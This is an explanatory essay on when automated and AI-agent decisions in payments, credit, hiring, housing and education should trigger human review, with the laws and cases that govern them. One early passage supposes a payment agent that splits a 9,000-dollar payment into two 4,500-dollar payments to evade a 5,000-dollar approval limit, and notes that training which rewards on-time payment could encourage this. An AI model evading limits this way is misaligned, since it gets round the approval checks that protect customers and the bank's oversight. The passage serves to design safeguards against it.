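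Bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would raise the figure to 30,000 dollars. That year the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) lowered it for money-transfer and cheque-cashing businesses in parts of California and Texas near the Mexican border. In March it ordered them to report cash transactions above 200 dollars, which would cover many people cashing a week's wages. It raised the local threshold to 1,000 dollars when it renewed the order in September.

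An AI agent cannot hand over banknotes, so the cash report rarely applies to what it does. But inflation will also erode any fixed sum in an agent's settings. If a bank sets a 5,000-dollar limit and never updates it, the limit will catch slightly smaller payments, in real terms, every year. Linking the limit to inflation would prevent this.

A fixed threshold also gives people a reason to stay just under it. In 1988 a gambler named Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino 160,000 dollars and tried to pay 100,000 of it in cash. The casino told him it would have to report any cash payment above 10,000 dollars but could accept a cashier's cheque, so he went from bank to bank buying cheques for less than 10,000 dollars each. Splitting up transactions to avoid a report is called structuring, and it is a federal crime even when the money is honestly earned. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction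 in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors must still prove that the person meant to avoid the report.

Intent matters because many people handle sums just below 10,000 dollars for ordinary reasons. A restaurant may take 9,500 dollars on a good weekend. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators confirmed that a bank need not file a suspicious-activity report merely because a transaction is close to the threshold.

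### How an agent could split a payment without being told to

Suppose a bank limits its agent to payments of 5,000 dollars, and a customer asks the agent to pay her builder 9,000 dollars by Friday. The software rejects the payment and returns a message that anything above 5,000 dollars needs approval. The agent may then send 4,500 dollars twice. It can do this without being told to evade the limit, simply because two smaller payments complete the task on time.

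Training could make this more likely. If developers reward an agent for each invoice it pays on time and count a payment held for approval as a failure, they are rewarding it for splitting payments. A group of agents could also split a payment without any one of them seeing the whole, for example if three agents each handle some of the builder's invoices and each has its own 5,000-dollar limit. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* discusses composite actions, in which one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it, and recommends testing such a system as a whole.

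The law on structuring is little help here because it concerns cash reports and depends on a person's purpose. The bank needs a limit that works whatever the reason for the split. The usual solution is to count payments together. If the bank holds any payment that would take the total to one recipient above 5,000 dollars within 30 days, it will catch the second payment of 4,500 dollars.

The European regulation already does this for small payments. A provider may skip authentication for a remote payment of up to 30 euros if the customer's earlier payments since the last authentication total no more than 100 euros, or number no more than five. Read literally, the rule allows four 30-euro payments under the running total or six under the count, so someone who tried to split a 600-euro purchase into twenty parts would have to authenticate after 120 or 180 euros.

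The period over which the bank adds up payments matters as much as the sum. A $5,000 daily limit lets $35,000 through in a week. A separate limit for each recipient fails if the agent pays several accounts that belong to the same builder. The bank can add a combined limit for all recipients, but an honest wholesaler whose agent pays forty suppliers will soon reach it.

Approving a whole batch works better for the wholesaler. Under the European regulation, a customer can approve several payments at once with a code that is valid only for those payees and that total. She sees that forty suppliers will receive a total of 62,000 dollars and approves once, and the agent cannot add a forty-first. She has to read the list, though, because otherwise the bank has a record of her consent to payments she hasn't checked.

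These limits should be in the payment software, where the agent cannot change them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* puts caps on transaction size and frequency in the "tool layer", along with the agent's credentials. The limits should also apply to the customer's account rather than to each agent, or ten agents will together have ten times the limit.

### What governs agents' payments now

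Payment and technology companies have started to build limits into the permissions that customers give agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, released in September 2025, records a customer's permission in signed digital documents called mandates. A customer who is present signs the exact basket and price, while one who is away signs in advance what the agent may buy and on what conditions, such as a maximum price. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe released the same month, uses a payment token that works with only one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time.

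The customer chooses these amount triggers, which is an advantage because she knows better than her bank what she can afford to lose. They also help settle disputes about whether she authorised a purchase. But they do not stop an agent from buying a non-refundable flight on the wrong day for less than the maximum price. And a customer who signs a new 200-dollar mandate whenever her agent asks has no overall limit unless she or her bank adds one.

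Advance permission also seems to fit the European rules poorly. When a provider applies strong authentication to a remote payment, the customer must know the amount and the payee, and any change to either cancels the approval code. This protects the customer well against an agent that alters a payment after she has approved it. But a customer who tells her agent to buy a printer from whichever shop is cheapest doesn't yet know the shop or the price. Unless an exemption applies, she would have to approve the purchase once the agent has found them.

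She could instead add a payee to her list of trusted recipients. She must authenticate to create or change the list, but the provider may then skip authentication for payments of any size to anyone on it. An agent that has misread an invoice could therefore send a trusted builder 90,000 dollars instead of 9,000. The list protects against paying the wrong person but not the wrong amount, so a bank that lets agents use it should also keep an amount trigger.

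*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* sorts a financial agent's actions into twelve classes, mainly by how reversible they are. Blocking a card is partially reversible. Moving funds is irreversible, and so is filing a regulatory report, which also has legal effect. Changing access permissions and creating further agents come last, because they increase what the agent can do. Each institution decides what its agent may never do alone, and must state which classes the agent may use and which it may not.

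Under that scheme, an agent that can only read data ranks as less dangerous than one that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. That ranking is right about the action itself, although the paper notes that access to sensitive data can make even a read-only agent risky. The classes don't depend on the amount, so a $9 wire and a $9 million wire both count as irreversible movements of funds. An institution would still need a trigger based on amount within that class.

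*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* points out that American banking regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from their April 2026 guidance on model risk.

### Evidence from 177,000 agent tools

It is hard to know how often agents move money because banks and software companies rarely publish the data. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied the question by looking at the tools that developers publish for agents. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect an AI model to outside software. A developer publishes a small program called an MCP server, which offers one or more tools for tasks such as reading a calendar or sending a payment.

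Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, collected possible servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and the registry Smithery. A language model checked the 73,338 candidates and identified 19,388 real servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026. The model then classified each tool by whether it reads data, reasons about it or acts on the outside world. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked a sample of 100 tools and agreed with the model's classifications 81 per cent of the time.

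To estimate stakes, Stein matched the tools to occupations in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that includes survey data on how workers' decisions usually affect other people or their employer's reputation or finances. Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. The main exception was finance, where high-stakes occupations had more action tools than expected from the overall pattern. The number of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

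The number of payment servers rose 34-fold, while the total number of tools rose about 36-fold over the same period. Payment tools seem to have grown at about the same rate as tools overall, so the figures do not show that developers are turning towards payments in particular. The finding about financial occupations also calls for caution, because Stein's fitted curve relating stakes to number of tools explains only about 3 per cent of the variation between occupations.

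The measure of stakes is also weak because it describes a job rather than an action. A tool that helps a financial manager format a spreadsheet gets the same score as one that helps her send a million dollars. Stein notes that tools for high-stakes occupations typically support their less serious tasks, such as processing medical images rather than authorising prescriptions. The survey question also combines harm to other people with harm to the employer, and a threshold should separate the two.

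The data also do not show what agents did with the tools. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download figures, and a download may mean only that a developer tried a tool once. Business management, finance and customer service together accounted for 18 per cent of the tools but only about 5 per cent of server downloads. But Stein could not observe the private tools that banks build for themselves, which probably handle the largest payments.

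General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, rose from 41 to 50 per cent of downloads, and almost all of these downloads were of tools that can act. An agent with a browser can log in to a bank's website and make a payment there, so a limit in a dedicated payment tool would not stop it. Stein suggests that developers and regulators could require human authentication for large financial transfers, but does not name a sum. The bank that holds the account is the best place for this check, because every payment passes through it, whichever tool the agent used.

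### When a lender says no

None of these limits would apply to a refused loan, so credit law makes the refusal itself the trigger. In the United States, a lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving the completed application, and must either give the specific reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. The duty is the same for a $500 credit card and a $500,000 mortgage. Under Regulation B, business applicants with annual revenue above $1 million have a weaker right to notice, whatever the size of the loan.

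The lender must give its real reasons, and it cannot simply tell the applicant that she failed to meet its internal standards or that her score was too low. If the reason is "Your income is too low for the amount you requested", she learns that a smaller loan might succeed. If it is "Delinquent past or present credit obligations", she knows to check her credit file, where she may find a debt that belongs to someone else. Offering much less than she requested also counts as a refusal unless she accepts the offer, so an agent cannot avoid the duty to give reasons by approving $200 of a $10,000 request.

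The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules, issued guidance in 2022 and 2023 saying that lenders must give specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025 along with dozens of other documents. Lenders still have this duty because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, but they have less guidance on what counts as specific enough. The 2026 changes to Regulation B came from a November 2025 proposal that dealt mainly with other matters, including whether a lender is liable for a neutral policy that disadvantages a protected group.

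An AI agent makes it harder to give applicants accurate reasons for a refusal. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* describes an experiment on credit data in which a routine model update moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lender's cut-off and turn a refusal into an approval. An auditor with only the updated model could not reproduce the refusal, and that model's explanation did not account for it. An employee who reran the application to tell the applicant why she was refused would have the same problem.

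The remedy is for the lender to record the reasons for the refusal, the applicant's data and the model version at the time of the decision. Lenders already have to keep most records of consumer applications for 25 months. But *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* warns that a bank using another company's model may not be able to preserve the model, because the provider can change or withdraw it. The saved record must therefore be enough to explain the refusal without running the model again.

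The case also shows a limit of testing for consistency, since an agent that refuses every applicant always gives the same answer. In another of the paper's experiments, a system gave perfectly reproducible results on real credit applications but could no longer tell the applicants apart.

### The SCHUFA judgment

A lender may also rely on a score from another company, and it can then be unclear which of them made the decision. In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in court papers, after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions.

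The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is an automated decision under Article 22 of the EU's data protection law if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation because it had not refused the loan, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

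Under the judgment, a bank that uses agents cannot avoid the rules by having one system score the applicant and another send the refusal, or by having an employee confirm whatever the score indicates. This resembles the rule against splitting payments, but here the parts are steps in a decision. It is unclear how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the rules to apply. If a loan officer departs from the score in one case out of ten, the lender can argue that she makes the decisions, but an applicant can answer that the score determined the other nine.

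In a later case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month because an automated check suggested she might not pay. In February 2025 the Court held that she had a right to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A trigger set at any sensible amount would have missed so small a contract, yet a person without a phone may struggle to find work or reach a doctor.

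The European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, goes further than the American duty to give reasons. A consumer whose credit assessment involved automated processing of her data will be able to ask for an explanation from a person, give her own view and have the lender review the decision. The directive also removes the 200-euro minimum that excluded very small loans from its predecessor.

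### Why one bank needs both

A bank that used only an amount trigger would have to set the limit low enough to cover small loans, and would then review thousands of routine payments to find a few refusals. A refusal trigger alone would flag fewer actions, but would let the agent send any sum to anyone without review.

The bank can also measure mistaken payments more easily than mistaken refusals. When an agent sends money to the wrong account, the customer usually notices and complains, so the bank can measure its error rate and adjust the limit. But if an agent approves 800 loans and refuses 200, the bank will eventually find out how many of the 800 borrowers failed to repay, but never how many of the 200 rejected applicants would have repaid. Because it can't count these errors, the bank can't set a ceiling for refusals that rises as errors fall, like the European one for card payments.

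Giving reasons partly makes up for this, because the applicant can point out a mistake that the bank would otherwise miss. But many people will not respond to the letter, so the bank should also have a person examine a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody disputes.

A bank that lets a fraudulent payment through generally has to refund the customer, so it has good reason to choose a sensible limit. This is partly why the FCA could let banks set their own contactless limits without leaving customers exposed. The loss from a wrongful credit refusal, however, falls mainly on the applicant, so the law has to set the trigger for refusals.

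Even together, the two triggers miss some high-stakes decisions. Suppose a fraud-screening agent declines a customer's card when she tries to buy $60 of insulin. The amount is far below any reasonable limit, and Regulation B does not generally treat a declined purchase at the till as a refusal of credit. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* cites real-time card screening as an example of a system that may act without a person's approval, which is reasonable when the decision takes milliseconds and most customers can pay another way. To catch this case, the bank would need a trigger based on how the refusal affects the customer.

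## Employment, housing and education: triggers set by the effect on a person

A trigger that catches the declined insulin purchase must depend on how much the decision matters to the person. It must also depend on how large a part the system played, because almost every decision a large employer or landlord makes now involves software, even if only to store the files.

Lawmakers largely agree on which decisions matter, including those about jobs and university places almost everywhere, but they disagree about how much an AI system must contribute to a decision for the law to apply. Suppose a retailer receives 400 applications for a job. An agent scores them all, and a manager studies the scores and the files before choosing eight people to interview. Some laws cover the agent because its scores may have influenced her, while others don't because she made the choice.

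### How large a part the system must play

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. A company may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

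Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, the retailer might try to avoid it by having its manager approve whatever the agent proposes. European regulators say that token approval does not count as human involvement, and under the SCHUFA judgment a score is itself a decision if someone else draws strongly on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision instead. That would make automated decisions easier to justify but would not change which ones count as automated.

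Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and a company judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act also made automated decisions easier to justify, since a company may make most of them if it tells the person about the decision and lets her respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

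California and Colorado both impose new duties from 1 January 2027, which Zweifel-Keegan compares in *A view from DC* (2026). California's rules apply when technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that the business makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision (Taft, *Reminder*, 2026). If the retailer's manager meets these requirements, the rules do not apply, even if she agrees with nearly every score.

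A business within California's rules must notify people beforehand and let them either opt out or appeal to a person. Exceptions include tools that only assess how well someone would perform in a job or course, without unlawful discrimination. California also exempts businesses that fall below its privacy law's size limits, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. A small landlord could therefore let software reject every applicant without having any duty to them under these rules. Zweifel-Keegan points out that Colorado has no such exemption.

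### Colorado's "materially influence" test

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 replaced a 2024 law that never took effect. It covers decisions with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on a person's access to an opportunity or the terms they get. Mondaq's *Colorado's Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026) lists the fields as education, employment, residential property, finance, insurance, healthcare, and essential government services or public benefits. The law excludes fraud prevention, so it would probably not help the customer who needs insulin. The state's Department of Law also reads the law as not binding state and local governments. On that reading, the public benefits category covers little beyond private organisations.

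The system must also "materially influence" the decision, which means its output is "a non-de minimis factor" (more than trivial) and affects the outcome. The statute's examples include ranking, scoring and recommending, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026).

In August 2026 the Department asked for views on two standards for how large a part an output must play in a decision to count. Under Standard 1, an output could count even if other factors mattered more, as long as its part was not "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Standard 2 was more lenient to businesses and depended on whether other factors played a "significantly larger role". The Department chose Standard 2 for its interim draft in October.

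However, it kept a presumption from Standard 1. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) explains that a score or ranking of an individual is presumed to have influenced a decision if the decision was consistent with it and the decision-maker saw either the output itself or information it had screened. A business could rebut this by showing, for example, that the decision-maker had analysed substantial evidence herself or had applied the same cut-off to everyone. Its case would be weaker if it had told staff to treat the output as authoritative.

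The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objected to the presumption in both rounds of comments. Its September *Comment on Colorado ADMT* argued that agreement between a tool's output and a person's decision does not show that one caused the other. Crenshaw (2026) repeated the point for the Chamber in October, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. He added that the presumption "penalizes accuracy", because a careful reviewer will often agree with a good tool, and that it weakens the incentive to have people review decisions at all. He wanted the Department to drop the consistency test and consider the reviewer's knowledge, independence and authority instead.

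The Chamber is right that agreement between the agent and the manager is weak evidence that she relied on it, especially in hiring, where employers reject most applicants. If each would reject 90 per cent of the 400 applicants and their judgments are unrelated, she rejects 360 people, and the agent recommends rejecting about 324 of the same people. The presumption would then apply to nine-tenths of her rejections, even though she ignored the agent.

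Even so, there is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the employer, because a rejected applicant cannot find out how the manager reached her decision. The employer can have the manager record her own view before she sees the score. It can also hide the score for a random sample of applicants. If managers invite 8 per cent of low-scoring applicants when they cannot see the score and 2 per cent when they can, then about six in every hundred low-scoring applicants miss out on an interview because the manager saw the score. If the presumption is applied to an employer by mistake, the employer has the nuisance of giving notices and explanations but can still use the score.

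Crenshaw also asked the Department to confirm that the law does not cover fixed rules set by people, such as a minimum qualification. That is reasonable for a rule like "no driving licence, no interview", because the employer has made the judgment and the software only applies it. It is much less reasonable for a cut-off on a model's score, because the model still produces the score that each applicant is judged on. Even with a fixed rule, an agent can misread a CV and miss the driving licence.

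Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that some speakers at the October hearing wanted the test to depend on how much people relied on the tool, while others supported the presumption. The Department adopted final rules in November. Under the rules, as summarised in Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), an output may materially influence a decision if the person responsible reviews it, if it filters, organises or narrows the information they consider, or if it makes the decision without meaningful human involvement.

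Enforcement may start later than January because xAI, which develops the Grok models, has sued to block the law. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the company has 28 days after the rules are adopted to ask for an injunction, and a court order bars the Attorney General from enforcing the law until 14 days after the ruling on that request. Applicants cannot sue under the law themselves. Until the end of 2030, the Attorney General must generally give a business 60 days to correct a violation before seeking penalties.

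The law requires a business to tell people in advance that it uses a covered system, whatever the outcome. Its other duties apply only after an adverse outcome, which includes materially worse terms as well as a refusal. The business must then give an explanation within 30 days, a chance to correct wrong data and, where "commercially reasonable", a human review. Under the October draft, whether a review is commercially reasonable depends on factors such as the size of the harm, whether it is reversible and the cost of the review. The formula for when a review is worthwhile uses much the same quantities, but the draft does not attach numbers to them.

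### The EU's closed list

The EU's AI Act classifies systems before anyone uses them. Its Annex III lists specific high-risk uses in eight areas. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe this list as exhaustive, so software that books interview rooms is not high-risk just because it is used in employment. The Commission can add uses to the list, but a regulator or court cannot add one just because it seems equally harmful.

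A system's class depends on the purpose its provider intends for it. A provider can't avoid the high-risk class just by leaving recruitment out of the description. If it presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. This matters for general-purpose agents because their sellers often advertise how much they can do.

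A provider also cannot lower a system's risk class by adding a human. According to the draft, a person's involvement does not change what the system is for. The opposite rule would also be self-defeating, because a provider that supplied the human oversight the Act requires for high-risk systems would then escape that requirement.

Article 6(3) does exempt some systems on the list. The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies, and must show that the system does one of the following:

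- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
- performs a preparatory task before an assessment.

A university's software may sort applications by the level of course applied for, because that is a narrow procedural task. Scoring or ranking them goes further because it involves a value judgment. A tool that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions does preparatory work, but recommending a result in the case goes beyond preparation. A person's role can matter only as evidence of how limited the system's task is.

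The exemption also does not apply if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance, health or reliability. Most software that assesses job applicants does this, so the exemption is useful mainly for tasks that support a decision, such as scanning and filing documents.

A provider could build a recruitment system from many small agents. One might extract dates and qualifications from CVs, another compare them with the job description, a third score the applicants and a fourth send the rejections. The first would probably qualify for the exemption on its own. Under the draft, however, the provider must treat agents as one system if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, and the exemption does not apply to the individual agents. This seems right even for an agent that only extracts data, because if it misses an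 applicant's degree, the scoring agent will give that applicant a low score. A component falls outside the system only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the assessment.

The guidelines are a consultation draft that the Commission plans to finalise after feedback. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The postponement to 2 December 2027 gives providers more time to classify their systems, but applicants will have to wait longer for the rules to protect them. Systems that form part of regulated products, such as machinery, have until 2 August 2028.

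The table applies each law to the retailer whose manager studies every file.

| Law | Effect on the person | Part the system must play | Covers the retailer's agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Legal or similarly significant effect | Decision based solely on automated processing | No, unless the manager merely follows the score |
| UK 2025 Act | Legal or similarly significant effect | No meaningful human involvement | No |
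| California's rules | Provision or denial of a listed opportunity or service | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | No |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Material effect on access or terms | More than a trivial factor, and affects the outcome | Probably |
| EU AI Act, Annex III | A use on a closed list | Any, unless Article 6(3) exempts it | Yes |

California's rules are easier to satisfy and give employers a reason to pay for proper reviewers. But they depend on what the manager does unobserved, and an applicant can rarely prove that she didn't read the file. The AI Act avoids that problem because its duties don't depend on what the manager does, but this means careful employers have the same duties as careless ones.

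### Employment: being ranked, hired and dismissed

In one workplace example from Colorado's October draft, software scores candidates for promotion, and the manager also interviews everyone and reads their files. The presumption would still apply, National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) reports. It would also apply if the tool ranked applicants from "strongest" to "weakest" without giving numbers. An employer that hires from a staffing company's AI-generated shortlist would remain responsible for complying.

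An applicant whom a tool wrongly rejects for a single job may lose very little, because with 400 applicants the average chance of success is 0.25 per cent. The loss can be larger if many employers use the same tool. Suppose someone has a 2 per cent chance at each job. If the employers decide independently, 100 applications give him an 87 per cent chance of at least one offer. If they all use one model, and it makes the same mistake about him each time, he may get none.

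Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, a large American company that sells recruitment software. According to the lawsuit, he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used the software and received no offers. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that the employers made the decisions, but in July 2024 a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

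In May 2025 the court allowed people aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim against Workday if its software had allegedly denied them recommendations. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. The preliminary order found that the applicants had enough in common to proceed together. It did not decide whether the software had discriminated against anyone, which Workday denies.

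To bring a disparate-impact claim under American discrimination law, applicants must show that a practice disproportionately harmed a protected group, regardless of whether software "solely" decided or "materially influenced" the result. Such claims can address a pattern that nobody would notice in a single file, but only years after the rejections. They also don't help an applicant whom the tool misjudged for reasons unrelated to age, race or another protected characteristic.

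A dismissed worker usually loses more than a rejected applicant, because her family already depends on her wage. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard claims from drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic and treated the dismissals as automated decisions under Article 22.

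California banned dismissals by AI alone in September 2026. Such a ban is easy to justify, since dismissals are far less common than job rejections and an hour of a manager's time matters little compared with someone's livelihood. But, as with "solely" in the GDPR, it is unclear how much a person must do for the decision to count as theirs. A warehouse manager can dismiss twelve people by signing a list of their names and productivity scores, and the employer will then say that a person decided.

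### Housing: a score and a deposit

In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that would have covered much of her rent. SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, gave her a score of 324, below the landlord's minimum of 443. She offered references showing that she had paid her rent on time for years. The management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

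Louis and others sued, alleging that the score discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants because it counted credit history but not vouchers. SafeRent argued that it did not make housing decisions. In 2024 it settled for about $2.3 million and accepted five-year limits on how it scores and makes recommendations about applicants with vouchers. It did not admit liability, and the settlement did not determine whether the score was unlawful.

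Her case would be easy under any test based on what people did, since nobody at the management company could change the outcome. It is harder under Annex III, which does not name private renting. A tenant score is high-risk there only if it counts as an evaluation of creditworthiness or falls under another listed use. A closed list gives companies certainty, but it can leave out a decision as serious as the loss of a home.

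Many housing decisions set the terms of a tenancy rather than refuse it. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gave the example of a tenant who must pay two months' rent as a deposit instead of one because software scored her risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100. Under that draft, the landlord would have had to tell her the score and the data behind it. According to Mondaq, the October draft dropped the separate duty to state the principal reasons for a decision, although some of its examples still referred to those reasons.

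If her rent is 1,500 dollars, the extra deposit is also 1,500 dollars. A tenant with savings can pay this and get it back when she leaves, but one without savings will lose the flat. Colorado's definition includes worse terms if they are likely to limit access materially, so it can cover her case. California's covers only the "provision or denial" of housing, so the landlord could argue that it doesn't apply because she was offered the flat.

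Federal law gives American tenants a narrower protection. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a landlord who refuses an applicant because of a screening report must tell her so and name the company that supplied it, so that she can dispute errors such as someone else's eviction. Under Federal Trade Commission guidance, the same duty applies when the landlord asks for a larger deposit or a co-signer. This would not have helped Louis much, because her complaint was about how SafeRent weighed the data.

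The federal government has meanwhile retreated from the kind of discrimination claim she brought, which is based on a practice's effects and doesn't require proof of intent. An executive order in April 2025 told agencies to give such claims low priority, and in January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed removing its regulations on them. Tenants can still sue under the Fair Housing Act, but they can expect less federal help.

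### Education: admission, grading and exam monitoring

Annex III covers education more directly than housing. It lists systems that decide admission, evaluate learning, assess which level of education suits someone, and detect forbidden behaviour during tests. California's and Colorado's rules cover access to education, but a single mark might not count as a decision about access unless a place or a qualification depends on it.

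Texas uses software to mark written answers in its state tests. The Texas Education Agency introduced it widely in the 2023–24 school year, after training it on about 3,000 answers that people had marked. The software scores every answer and estimates its confidence in the score. If confidence is low or the answer is of an unfamiliar kind, a person rescores it. The agency planned for people to rescore about a quarter of the answers and expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year.

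A trigger based on uncertainty, which sends an essay to a human marker when the scoring engine has low confidence, makes sensible use of scarce markers, but it does not account for how much the mark affects the student. In Texas, a ten-year-old can do badly without losing much, while an older student must pass English tests to graduate from high school. The trigger also misses unusual essays that the engine wrongly scores as bad with high confidence.

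Suppose an engine scores one answer from each of 100,000 students on a test they need for graduation, and people rescore 25,000 of those answers under the confidence rule. If the engine is wrong about 4 per cent of the rest, 3,000 errors remain, most of which will not change whether a student passes. Now suppose that 5,000 students are within a point of the pass mark, and that people have already rescored a quarter of their answers. Checking the other 3,750 would add 15 per cent to the markers' work and cover the students for whom one point matters most. An effect trigger would work well here as an addition to the confidence rule.

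Texas also lets families ask for a rescore, but they must pay $50 if the score does not rise. The fee discourages hopeless requests, but it also discourages parents who are short of money, even if their child has a good case.

Exam monitoring can harm students before anyone makes a decision about them. Robin Pocornie, a Black student in Amsterdam, said monitoring software repeatedly failed to detect her face in 2020 and that she had to take exams with a lamp shining on her face. In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough evidence to presume discrimination. In 2023 it concluded that the university had rebutted that presumption about the software, but criticised how the university had handled her complaint.

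Nobody accused the student of cheating or lowered her mark, so a law triggered by a "decision" would be hard to apply to her experience. Annex III can cover it because monitoring is a listed use. Its duties apply to the system from the start, whether or not a teacher later acts on a warning.

### A pile that nobody reads to the end

Suppose the retailer's agent no longer makes recommendations or shows scores, and only ranks the 400 applications by suitability. The manager reads from the top and stops after 60, when she has found eight people to interview. The retailer rejects the other 340 applicants without anyone having read their applications.

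The agent's ranking determined which applicants the manager read, although the retailer can say that she rejected the rest by choosing where to stop. If the pile had been in random order, she would also have stopped early and left most applicants unread, but each would have had the same chance of being among the first 60. The agent took that chance away from the person in 341st place because of something it inferred about that applicant.

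Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on what counts as the decision. If it is the choice of eight people, the manager made it, but if it is the rejection of applicant 341, no person considered her. In that case, the SCHUFA reasoning suggests that the ranking itself might be the decision, since the manager drew strongly on it. The British test supports the same reading, because it is hard to see meaningful human involvement when nobody opened her file.

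California's rules would not cover the manager who read all 400 files, but they probably cover this manager, because she did not analyse any other information about applicant 341. The retailer might still avoid offering an opt-out or an appeal by using the exception for tools that only assess ability to do the job.

Colorado's law excludes tools that solely organise or present information for human review, but the exclusion probably doesn't cover this agent, even though the wording seems to describe it. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) reads the exclusion narrowly and expects most tools that produce an evaluation of a person not to qualify. The statute also names ranking as a form of influence. Sorting by suitability therefore almost certainly falls outside the exclusion, although sorting by date of arrival would qualify. The EU draft draws nearly the same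 line, so the agent would be high-risk there.

SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the American securities industry, argued against this result in its comments on the August draft. It asked Colorado to accept that sorting accounts, applications or transactions for human review does not materially influence the reviewer's decision. Otherwise, it warned, the rules could make human review at the initial stage very difficult or impossible. The argument has some merit, because a bank that is short of reviewers should put the riskiest payments first.

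SIFMA's argument is sound when people whose cases go unread get what they asked for, but weak otherwise. If the bank releases the payments it does not check, sorting does not harm those customers. The retailer rejects the 340 applicants it does not read, so for them the sorting works as a refusal.

SIFMA also wanted businesses to be able to deny human review of high-volume decisions, such as job rejections, when review is commercially unreasonable, provided they state the criteria behind the rejection. That would work for an applicant rejected for lacking a driving licence, but it works badly when applicants are ranked, because someone ranked 341st did not fail any criterion and might have been tenth in a weaker field.

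An institution can have a person look at every application without reviewing each one in full. For several years, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a model trained on past admissions decisions to score applicants for its doctoral programme. A person still looked at every application, but spent much less time on those with very low or very high scores. The model's developers reported that the number of full reviews fell by 71 per cent. The university dropped the model in 2020 amid criticism that it could reproduce old biases, which a quick look by someone who had seen the score might not correct.

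The retailer could instead have the manager read 20 of the 340 at random, without telling her where they ranked. If she would have interviewed one of the 20, the best estimate is that she would have interviewed 17 of the 340, though the true number could be anywhere from almost none to about 85. Reading 20 files from each of 20 vacancies would take a few hours and give a much more reliable estimate.

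## Healthcare and insurance: review of refusals but not approvals

If a person had to read every application before the retailer rejected it, the manager could not stop reading after 60. Many American health insurers now work under a similar rule, which requires a clinician to decide each refusal but not each approval. The rule creates much less work for insurers than it would for the retailer, because insurers approve most requests while employers reject most applicants.

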